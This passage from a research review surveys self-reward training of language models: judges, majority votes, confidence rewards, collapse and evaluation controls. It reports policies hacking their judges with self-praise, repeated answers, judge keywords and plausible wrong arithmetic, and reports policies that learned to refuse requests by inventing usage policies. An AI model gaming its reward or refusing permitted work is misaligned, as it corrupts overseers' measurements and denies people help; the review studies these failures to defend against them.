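The policy exploited a feature sooner when good answers already tended to have it, probably because training towards good answers made the feature more common too. In code repair, the policy would probably exploit explanatory comments early if correct patches tend to include them. Two further runs showed no hacking. Training can only reinforce what the policy sometimes writes, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were so rare in those tasks that the policy would have needed much longer to find them.

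The bonus for self-praise damaged more than the model's style. Training with it lowered Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4.

### Rewarding a model for its own "yes"

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show that self-judgement worked at first and then failed, though on school mathematics rather than code. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction training, on GSM8K. The model generated six solutions to each problem. It was then given each solution followed by the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log of the probability it assigned to "yes". The update was a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The current policy always served as the judge,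 without access to the true answers.

Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, averaged over six runs, and stayed close to that of a comparison model rewarded only for matching the true answer. Some of this rise may come from learning the required format, which a judge can reward without being able to do the mathematics. The model had to put its final answer in a marked box, and the judge was instructed to count an answer as incorrect if bad formatting hid it.

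A frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as the changing judge. Frozen judges from other model families also raised accuracy, but with two of them, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, it later began to decline.

The self-judged model eventually declined too. When Rentschler and Roberts kept training it long after its accuracy had levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others used empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

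In one example, a customer has ordered $15 worth of food and needs to reach $18 for free delivery, so the right answer is 3. The hacked model answered 12 before doing any arithmetic, then wrote that the order was $18 and finished with 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever the question suggests.

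The Qwen Team describes a similar problem in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trained models to predict what a terminal, a website or other software would return. During training, the model inserted phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a system that improves prompts automatically. After detecting that a judge favoured certain keywords, the system rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a preamble full of them.

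### Wrong answers that look right

Rentschler and Roberts' model improved before it began to hack. A closely related model trained on the same kind of problem didn't improve in Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and judged them without seeing the true answers. It then trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on all 1,319 test problems, using true answers that were not used in training.

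The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, averaged over three runs, while the share that were correct went from 21 to 20 percent. Three further rounds in a smaller test changed little. When Zhou used the true answers as the reward instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate stayed level, so the DPO algorithm did not cause the inflated acceptance rate.

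Accuracy was low by design. Zhou turned off the policy's step-by-step reasoning and made it reply in a short, fixed format. The same model could solve 93 percent of the problems when it was free to reason. The purpose was to leave plenty of room for error, which limits how large the gap between judge and truth can get. If a is the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

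gap = (1 − a) · f − a · m.

The gap can't exceed 100 percent minus the model's accuracy. At 20 percent accuracy, it can reach 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured 74. With reasoning turned on, a similar model started at 84 percent accuracy, so the limit was about 16 points, and the measured gap was 9.

The wrong answers that fooled the judge after training were shorter on average than before. They were cleanly written but contained arithmetic errors. A filter for padding or self-praise would therefore miss them. They also fooled judges that had no part in the training:

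| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy itself | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76 | 92 |

Hacking doesn't happen in every run. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. In three runs the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, while in the other two the acceptance rate didn't rise. A single run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a training set-up is safe.

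### Sixteen programs for each problem

Zhou's test on code involved choosing programs but no training. Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning turned on, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems. The same model judged each program by reading it, and Zhou ran all 1,920 programs against hidden tests. The training loop also uses the program the judge rates highest as the chosen half of a preference pair, so the experiment shows what a round of training would reward.

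With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that passed the tests. With 16 to choose from, the judge accepted the selected program for about 88 percent of problems, but only 29 percent of the selected programs passed, a gap of 59 points. A random pick would have passed 27 percent of the time, so the judge's choice was hardly better than chance.

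Some of the widening occurs because a judge that evaluates more programs is more likely to accept at least one, whether or not any is correct. On problems that all 16 programs failed, no judge could have picked a correct one.

In Zhou's single-program tests, the judge accepted about 88 percent of correct programs and 45 percent of wrong ones, so it was of some use. But if it could tell correct programs from wrong ones for the same problem, choosing among 16 should have helped more. Much of its apparent skill may come from recognising which problems the model can solve, which would not help it rank several patches for the same bug.

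Larger judges had smaller but still substantial gaps: 38 points for Qwen3-8B and 52 for Gemma 3 12B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the wording of the prompt mattered more than the code. With a strict prompt, it rejected so many programs that the gap was −11 points. With a lenient prompt, the gap on the same programs was +72 points.

### Adding more judges

Rentschler and Roberts found that with an ensemble, a group of judges whose scores the system combines, the reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but accuracy still collapsed with long training. An ensemble seems a natural defence because a trick that fools one judge might not fool another. Theirs combined the policy's own verdict with those of three frozen models, Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Mistral Nemo. The reward was the average of the four log-probabilities of "yes", which is a fairly strict rule. If three judges give "yes" a probability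 of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 0.29.

Zhou tried a stricter rule, accepting an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B all accepted it. After the policy trained on its own verdicts, this panel still accepted 55 percent of the policy's wrong answers in one run, and 65 percent on average over three. If the judges' mistakes in that run had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 48 percent, the product of their individual acceptance rates (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92).

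Zhou argues that all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, any sensible rule for combining their votes is too. Training can therefore raise the panel's score by making wrong answers more plausible. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, a judge outside the panel, rose from 56 to 85 percent.

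On code, a panel of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B accepted 16 percent of wrong programs, while its strictest member alone accepted 26 percent. The reduction is useful, but the programs came from a policy that had not been trained against any judge.

### A few known answers

A small amount of outside information worked better than extra judges. Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into the judge's prompt for some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable through the long training run when they did this for 10 percent of problems, and slipped only slightly when they did it for 1 percent. They trained on 96 prompts at a time, so 1 percent means about one known answer per update.

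They suggest that these problems anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help. A trick that raises the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the judge detects that the answer is wrong and gives "yes" a probability of 0.001, the reward falls by 6.8. With these made-up but plausible numbers, the loss on one problem with a known answer could cancel the trick's gain on about 70 others.

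This would be harder to copy in a repair system. A maths problem has one final number, which the judge can easily compare with the true one. A correct patch may look quite different from the developer's fix, as in the leap-year example, so showing the judge that fix would help less. Test results on a few bugs would be a closer equivalent. ZeroCoder's ten labelled problems, about 1 percent of its training set, also helped, but ZeroCoder scored programs by running them, so the labels were not correcting a judge that reads code.

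*Qwen-AgentWorld* also used an anchor. A tenth of the reward came from programs that checked some of the predictions, and the rest came from the judge. The Qwen Team also hid the model's reasoning from the judge and told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fully predictable.

A small labelled set can still mislead a team that uses it to adjust the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge whose prompt reached 80 percent agreement with human labels on 15 directories of code. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt produced 51.9 percent agreement.

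### Making the judge solve the problem first

Zhou also tested ways to improve the judge without known answers. Telling it to work out the solution and reject anything doubtful wasn't enough, since it still accepted 72 percent of the trained policy's wrong answers. Two stricter procedures brought this down to about 1 percent on GSM8K:

- In the commit-first procedure, the judge sees the policy's answer but must write down its own answer before comparing the two.
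- In blind solving, the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and accepts that answer only if it matches.

Blind solving still accepted 97 percent of correct answers. When used as a training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This prevented reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly the same.

Both procedures take more computation than ordinary judging. In the Gemma experiment, the blind solver could reason and write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge was limited to 256, so some of the benefit may come from the extra reasoning. Blind solving needs only one solution per problem, which can be reused for every answer the policy wrote, whereas a commit-first judge has to write a new solution for each answer it reads.

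Blind solving also needs answers that a program can match exactly, but two correct patches may contain different code. Zhou therefore tested only the commit-first procedure on LiveCodeBench. The judge sketched its own algorithm before grading each program, with up to 24,576 tokens to work out a solution. The table shows the gap between acceptance and test results when the judge chose from 16 programs.

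| Judge | Ordinary judging (points) | Own solution first (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, the policy itself | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 22.5 |

The procedure helped the 8-billion-parameter judge but slightly widened the gap when the policy judged itself, because most of the policy's own solutions were wrong. Requiring a complete program instead of a sketch gave similar results. On code, the procedure therefore worked only when the judge was a separate model stronger than the policy.

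For example, if the policy writes the overfitted patch for the leap-year bug nine times out of ten, its blind solution will contain the same mistake just as often. It would then accept an overfitted patch 90 percent of the time and a correct one 10 percent of the time. The remedy worked on GSM8K because the judge could reason and the policy could not, so the judge's solutions contained information that the policy's answers lacked. When both have the same abilities, blind solving rewards agreement among the model's own attempts, much like majority voting.

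### Where self-judging held up

Self-judging did well on open-ended tasks in *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The policy answers medical and scientific questions, each with a list of criteria for a good answer. A frozen copy of the starting policy decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the answer earns a set number of points for each one it meets.

Grad2Reward then divides those points among the answer's tokens, according to how much each token influenced the verdict. Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers e called an embedding. The method computes g, the gradient of the verdict's log-probability, which shows how that probability would change with small changes to e. The token's influence is

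b = g · e,

and a softmax function turns these values into shares that add up to one. A token with a large share gets more of the reward, so training can reinforce the passage that satisfied the criterion instead of the whole answer equally.

Training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with itself as the judge raised its average score on four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6. Larger judges, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, gave averages of 44.7 to 45.3, less than one point higher, even though the largest was twenty times the model's size.

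The supplied criteria probably account for part of this success. It is much easier to judge whether an answer recommends seeing a doctor than whether a program is correct. The criteria also give the judge outside information about what a good answer contains. For code repair, someone would have to write a similar list for each bug.

The scores came from two larger language models that applied the same kind of criteria, so an answer could score well just by looking good to a model. Zhang and colleagues report one result on questions with fixed correct answers. After training on open-ended science questions, the model scored 26.1 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard four-option multiple-choice questions where guessing would score 25 percent.

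### What might reconcile the results

One likely factor is whether the policy can reach correct answers at all. Rentschler and Roberts' model and Zhou's both began at 20 to 30 percent accuracy on GSM8K. Rentschler and Roberts' model could reason at length, so it could earn a "yes" by solving the problem. Zhou's could not, so its main way to raise the score was to make wrong answers more convincing. A repair policy will meet some bugs that it sometimes fixes, and for these self-judgement may favour the correct patch. It will also meet bugs beyond its ability, where every patch the judge accepts is wrong and training on those patches teaches the policy to write more like them.

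Training length also matters, as the late collapse in Rentschler and Roberts' experiment shows. Stopping early would have kept most of the gain, but choosing when to stop requires known answers to measure accuracy. Short training isn't always safe either, since Zhou's policy was hacking its judge within two rounds. High accuracy keeps the possible gap small at first, but it offers limited protection in a long run because the limit of 1 − a rises if accuracy falls.

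A stronger judge can delay hacking or change its form. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge learned tricks, such as rambling answers, that worked less well on the much stronger Claude 4.5 Opus. But Claude was not used in the training, so the policy had no chance to learn its weaknesses.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies on general instructions against judges that imitated a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, their scores rose during training while the larger model's scores eventually fell. When the judges reasoned first, the larger model's scores rose too, because the policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and state that the refusal was appropriate.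 One of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, won about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash when GPT-4.1 was the judge. High marks from a larger grader, like those in Grad2Reward, are therefore weak evidence of better answers. The reasoning judges also took a lot of compute, and by default Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run them as to train the policy.

A judge's training data may matter more than its size. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model on pairs of programs in which one had passed every supplied test and the other had failed at least one. The model then scored new programs from their source code. Programs that didn't parse got zero, and all others got a positive reward.

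Training Qwen3-8B-Base with these scores raised its average on four code-writing benchmarks from 25.0 to 38.6 percent, compared with 37.0 percent for training directly on test results. With a larger set of 44,000 problems, the average reached 39.6 percent and training was stable. On the same problems, training collapsed with a general-purpose reward model, and performance declined steadily with another code reward model. A judge that only reads code can therefore provide a useful training signal, but Zhu and colleagues needed 24,000 problems with verified tests to build one.

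## Drift and collapse when the model rewards its own habits

Self-reward training can fail even without a judge whose errors the policy can exploit. If the reward is the policy's confidence in an answer, or how often its samples agree, training makes likely answers more likely, whether they are right or wrong. Researchers call this sharpening. It helps on problems where the policy's most likely answer is correct and hurts on the others. Long runs can end in collapse, where the policy gives the same few outputs for every prompt.

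### How likely answers become likelier

Suppose the policy gives three answers to a problem, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the reward r for each answer is the log of its probability. The idealised update behind DPO multiplies each probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. When β = 1, the multiplier equals the answer's probability, so the update squares each probability before rescaling.

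| Round | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Chance that four samples include B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 6% |

Accuracy rises from 50 to 98 percent if A is correct, but if B is correct, the policy now rarely produces the right patch. A smaller β speeds up this shift. At β = 0.1, the update raises probabilities to the 11th power, which would take A above 0.99 in a single round, though real training steps cover only part of that distance.

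Majority voting has a similar effect. The most common answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so a full update multiplies the majority answer's odds by e^(1/β). With β = 1, A's probability would rise from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 over three updates.

### What the proofs cover

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that training on a single problem with majority voting as the reward ends with all the probability on the answer that was most probable at the start. They assume that the most common answer among the samples never changes, which is realistic if there are many samples, and that every update makes that answer more probable.

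The guarantees that Fu and colleagues give for log-probability rewards sound more encouraging, but they concern the same process. They bound the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ],

where the symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of pairs per round and T the number of rounds.
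- κ₀ describes the starting model. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's top answer.
- c is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round.
- γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up.

The proof also assumes that training can reach the ideal result of each update. The bound measures only confidence, so a wrong top answer can satisfy it.

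Only the term with κ₀ shrinks over the rounds. Since c covers every round, including the starting model, 1/√c is never smaller than √κ₀, so more rounds can at most halve the bound.

The bound is also weak for long outputs. If each token of the most likely 100-token patch has a probability of 0.9, the whole patch has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. With γ and δ both at 0.5, the bound would need about 600,000 pairs per round to drop below 100 percent.

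### Majority votes in practice

Training on majority votes often works well at first. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems, with 32 answers per problem. Accuracy on separate competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the training sets, the model did as well as when it was trained on the true answers. With the third, a harder set of about 17,400 problems called DAPO, it reached about 75 percent of the accuracy achieved with true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then got much worse.

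The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The policy had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that always giving the same answer maximizes this reward, because it makes all the samples agree. They recommend stopping training early.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed this collapse in a model whose reasoning was still readable. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using majority votes as the reward. By step 846 it answered 0 to every question. Asked about a sucrose solution of a given strength, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. All the samples agreed, so they all earned full reward, even though the model could still solve the problem.

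In the same experiments, only models with extra mathematical training improved under majority voting. Llama 3.2 3B learned from majority votes after Rahman and colleagues had trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions, but the standard instruction-tuned version did not. Self-certainty, which rewards next-token predictions that are far from uniform, led to collapse in every setting.

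Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already warned that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to everything. Their method, CoVo, also checks whether the intermediate steps of a solution point to its own final answer or to an answer from another sample. This could catch the sucrose case early on, but once every sample ends in 0, there is no other answer to compare. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, CoVo scored 68.2 percent on the 500 maths problems in MATH-500, two problems more than majority voting (67.8 percent) and four more than GRPO with true answers (67.4 percent).

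He and colleagues compared five confidence and agreement rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Nearly all their settings eventually led to a decline, and the most stable run lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through DAPO. The rewards failed in different ways:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each extra token lowers the product.
- Rewarding low entropy, averaged over tokens, led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.
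- Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly.

He and colleagues also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, with low entropy as the reward. On 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already gave, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

Collapse also depended on the number of training problems. With majority voting, training stayed stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. Another possible reason is that once all the samples for a problem agree, a method that compares each sample with its group gets no training signal from that problem. He et al. conclude that these rewards are safest for adapting a model to a small set of problems it is about to be given.

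### Why wrong votes can still help

One result doesn't fit the theory of a single problem. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems whose initial majority answers were almost all wrong, and its accuracy on two sets of competition problems still went up.

Training adds up the updates from a batch of problems and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) found that in batches of 64 to 128 problems, each problem's own update accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on whether they all push the model in the same direction.

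If 256 updates of equal size point in unrelated directions, their sum is about 16 times as long as one of them. If they all point the same way, it is 256 times as long. Correct labels share a direction, at least in part, so their effect grows faster with batch size than that of unrelated errors. In a very large batch, the error at right angles to the correct update, as a fraction of that update's size, approaches

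ε · (s_e / s_g) · √(ρ_e / ρ_g).

Here ε is the share of wrong labels, s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the error and the correct update for one problem, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how well the errors and the correct updates align across problems. If the errors are unrelated, ρ_e is zero and the misdirection disappears, no matter how many labels are wrong.

Experiments tested this on mathematics with five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The estimated cosine between the average majority-vote update and the average true-label update ranged from 0.997 to 1.013. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and sampling error can push estimates above 1. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 problems, yet the majority-vote update would still have improved the model's expected accuracy on 82 percent of them.

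The update kept its direction when up to 30 percent of the true labels were flipped at random, but lost it when the same share was flipped by a rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones.

This explains the early gains better than it explains long runs. Each measurement was taken at one moment in training, and the model trained on true answers still finished ahead. A policy's mistakes can also become more alike as it trains, with answering 0 to everything as an extreme example.

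In program repair, some errors would probably cancel out. A model that treats century years as never being leap years will mislabel a few date bugs, but the updates from other bugs should outweigh those errors. However, if the model habitually silences failures by catching every exception, that habit could win the vote on many unrelated bugs, and all of those labels would reinforce it.

### Exploration and second opinions

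One remedy is to reward variety. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) worked out how strong such a reward has to be. They use "exploration" for any part of the reward or loss that keeps probability spread over many answers.

In their simplest model, the policy chooses among n answers, earns more for answers it is likely to repeat, and feels a pull of strength c towards giving all answers equal probability. There are three regimes:

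- If c is below 1/n, the policy almost always settles on whichever answer was most likely at the start.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it always ends up spread evenly over all the answers.
- Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. A smaller c is enough to prevent collapse early on. If the other nine answers are equally likely, c must be above 0.23 when the leading answer has a probability of 0.3, and the full 0.28 is needed once it has reached 0.5.

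Another option is a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang calculate that its coefficient must exceed 1/log(G − 1) for groups of G samples. This threshold follows if the bonus is the negative log of an answer's share of the group. When G − 1 samples agree and one differs, the majority answer gets 1 more in reward, and the lone answer gets log(G − 1) more in bonus before the coefficient is applied. With 16 samples, the lone answer scores higher if the coefficient is above 0.37. In GRPO, the bonus has to be two to three times as large if the system adds it after dividing by the standard deviation instead of before.

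They tested the bonus by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH-500 problems with majority votes. It prevented collapse and raised pass@32, but pass@1 was lower than without it. Exploration that treats all answers alike can't change their ranking, so it doesn't correct a model that ranks a wrong answer first. It only keeps the right answer available for a test or another scorer to find. Raising the sampling temperature slows collapse in their model but doesn't stop it.

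The votes can also come from somewhere other than the current policy's answers to the same question. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests two alternatives. In one, the majority answer to a reworded question serves as the label for the original, and vice versa. In the other, a slowly updated average of past policies supplies the votes. Both make it harder for the policy to reward a bad habit it has suddenly picked up, but a misconception that survives rewording, or that the model had from the start, would still win the vote.

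Their results also include some evidence on code. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems only and then tested it on LiveCodeBench. Its score rose from 23.4 percent to 30.5 percent with either ordinary majority voting or true answers, and to 30.8 percent with voting through reworded questions.

### Agreement between programs

Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a reward based on the probability of the text can favour the wrong behaviour even when most of the policy's samples are right. Suppose the policy writes the overfitted leap-year patch in one form with probability 0.30, and the correct rule in ten different forms with probability 0.07 each. The policy is right 70 percent of the time, but squaring and rescaling the probabilities raises the overfitted patch's share to 65 percent after one round and 97 percent after two.

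The alternative is to compare what programs do. In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model write test inputs for a problem, without expected outputs. The system runs all the sampled programs on these inputs and scores each program by the share of inputs on which it returns the most common output.

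This removes the risk of a wrong expected value in a test, but an output now counts as right if most patches produce it. If nine of ten leap-year patches are overfitted and the inputs are 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, the overfitted patches score 1. The correct patch gives a different answer for 2000 and scores 0.75.

Xu and colleagues checked the scores against hidden tests on LiveCodeBench. For Qwen3-4B, 92 percent of programs that scored 0.5 or less were wrong, but so were 44 percent of those with a perfect score. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 91 and 52 percent. Low scores look reliable partly because about three quarters of all the programs these models write are wrong. A perfect score still roughly doubles the chance that a program is correct.

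Their method, ERPO, uses the scores mainly to discourage bad programs. It computes GRPO advantages for each group, then trains only on the worse-scoring half, where most advantages are negative. Lowering the probability of so many programs can make the output increasingly random, so ERPO also penalises entropy above a fixed ceiling. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, trained on LiveCodeBench problem statements. The last two columns are averages over three other benchmarks.

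| Training | LiveCodeBench pass@1 | LiveCodeBench pass@16 | Other benchmarks pass@1 | Other benchmarks pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 34.4 | 13.8 | 25.7 |
| GRPO on agreement scores | 27.8 | 30.9 | 13.3 | 22.1 |
| Penalties for low scores, no entropy ceiling | 25.7 | 39.4 | 14.9 | 33.2 |
| GRPO on the problems' public tests | 33.8 | 35.4 | 14.3 | 26.3 |
| ERPO | 36.7 | 46.3 | 25.4 | 39.3 |

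Training directly on agreement produced the expected sharpening. Pass@1 rose slightly on the training problems, while pass@16 fell because the programs became less varied. ERPO improved both, and its gains carried over to problems outside the training set. The entropy ceiling seems to matter a lot, since penalties without it barely changed pass@1 and soon led to a different kind of collapse, in which entropy grew uncontrollably.

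ERPO would make the correct leap-year patch even rarer. In a group of ten with nine overfitted patches, the correct one has the lowest score and an advantage of −3. The method depends on wrong programs disagreeing with one another more than correct ones do.

### Filtering tasks before training

In self-play, a model also invents the problems it trains on, so errors can enter through the problems too. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the reward from that of the data. They used one model as both the proposer, which wrote a Python program and an input, and the solver, which predicted the output. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed. A filter admitted a task only if the program ran and gave the same output twice.

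The solver was rewarded either for matching the real output or for agreement among its 16 answers. The proposer's reward was based on the solver's failures, judged against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. The table gives accuracy after training, compared with about 14 percent before.

| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | With filter (%) | Without filter (%) |
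|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | 71 | 0.2 |
| Real output | Agreement | 67 | 0.2 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 67 | 0.7 |
| Claimed output | Real output | – | 0.6 |

With the filter, rewarding the solver for agreement worked almost as well as rewarding it for the true output. Without the filter, even rewarding the true output wasn't enough, because the proposer began to write programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, which left no single right answer to learn. When the solver was rewarded for agreement instead, it converged within about 200 steps on answers that were nearly always unanimous but wrong.

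Surprisingly, in unfiltered runs that rewarded agreement among the solver's answers, the solver collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used real outputs. Pu and colleagues explain that such a proposer writes cleaner tasks, on which the solver's answers agree more easily.

To separate the two causes of collapse, they repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always give one definite output. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for the real output stayed near their starting accuracy of 53 percent, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 38 and 18 percent. Ambiguous tasks therefore explain why rewarding the real output failed in Python, but rewarding agreement can fail even without such tasks.

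A filter that lets bad tasks through does damage before the damage shows up in ordinary tests. Letting in 5 percent of the tasks the filter should have rejected widened the gap between the agreement reward and real accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44. At 40 percent, accuracy at predicting outputs had collapsed, but the average score on a mixed set of tests was still near its starting level.

Clean tasks don't always prevent collapse. DAPO's problems have definite answers, but majority voting on them still failed in long runs. A steady supply of new tasks may have helped in Pu and colleagues' experiments, or their runs may have been too short to show a later decline.

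For repair, a similar filter could run the failing test several times on the faulty code and drop any bug whose result varies or whose project doesn't build. This needs no reference patch, but it wouldn't keep invented bugs realistic.

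## How to check whether training improved repair

A model that repairs more bugs after self-reward training hasn't necessarily learned anything from its own judgements. It has also had more training, and it may have picked up the expected answer format or remembered fixes it had already seen. Five comparisons help to separate these explanations:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Continue SFT on correct fixes, from the same starting model and with equal compute | Any extra training on good code would have helped as much |
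| Train on the same preference pairs with random labels | The gain came from the patches or the training method, not the judgements |
| Use a scorer that played no part in training | The model learned to please its judge |
| Repeat each version with several random seeds | One run got lucky |
| Test on bugs absent from training | The model remembered the fixes |

### Equal training without the judgements

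At equal training compute, SFT needs more examples than DPO needs preference pairs. DPO computes updates for two patches per pair and also needs both patches' probabilities under the frozen copy. A backward pass is usually estimated to take twice as much compute as a forward pass, so if a forward pass takes one unit, an SFT example takes three and a preference pair takes eight. Ten thousand pairs therefore take about as much training compute as 27,000 SFT examples of the same length. Sampling and judging the patches takes additional compute.

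The SFT comparison can use reference patches, to test whether existing human fixes would have done as well, or the chosen patch from each pair, to test whether the rejected patches add anything. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the chosen answers mattered most in DPO, and the quality of the rejected ones much less. Plain SFT on the chosen patches might therefore produce most of the gain from DPO, as it did for CodeDPO.

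### Random labels

For the random-label control, a coin flip decides which patch in each pair counts as chosen. If m is the DPO margin for a pair, the expected loss is

½ · [−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)],

which is smallest at m = 0, where training starts. Random labels therefore give the policy no consistent push towards either kind of patch. Each pair keeps the label it drew, though, so the policy can still memorise labels and change in unpredictable ways. When CodeDPO's smallest model trained on randomly ordered pairs, its HumanEval score fell by about ten points.

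The control should keep the same pairs and change only the labels. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026), which concerns clinical text, used a looser version with three seeds. It drew two candidates at random from the same pool and also picked the preferred one at random, so a difference in results could come from the choice of pairs or from the labels.

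An experiment on math problems shows why the control is worth running. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 0 or 1 at random. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose 21.4 points from 49.4 percent, compared with 29.1 points when the reward depended on whether the answer was correct.

Much of the gain seems to come from a habit the model already had. Before training, 65 percent of its answers contained Python code, which it wrote as a way of reasoning and never ran. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6 percent. Making the untrained model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points.

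A fair comparison needs a good prompt for the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting model than official or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured properly.

### Which models random rewards helped

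Shao and colleagues tested ten models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved with random rewards, but more slowly. Both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one, even a reward for wrong answers. The Llama 3 and OLMo2 models mostly improved little or got worse with uninformative rewards.

Later experiments with random rewards found gains in other models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a run with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before training became unstable.

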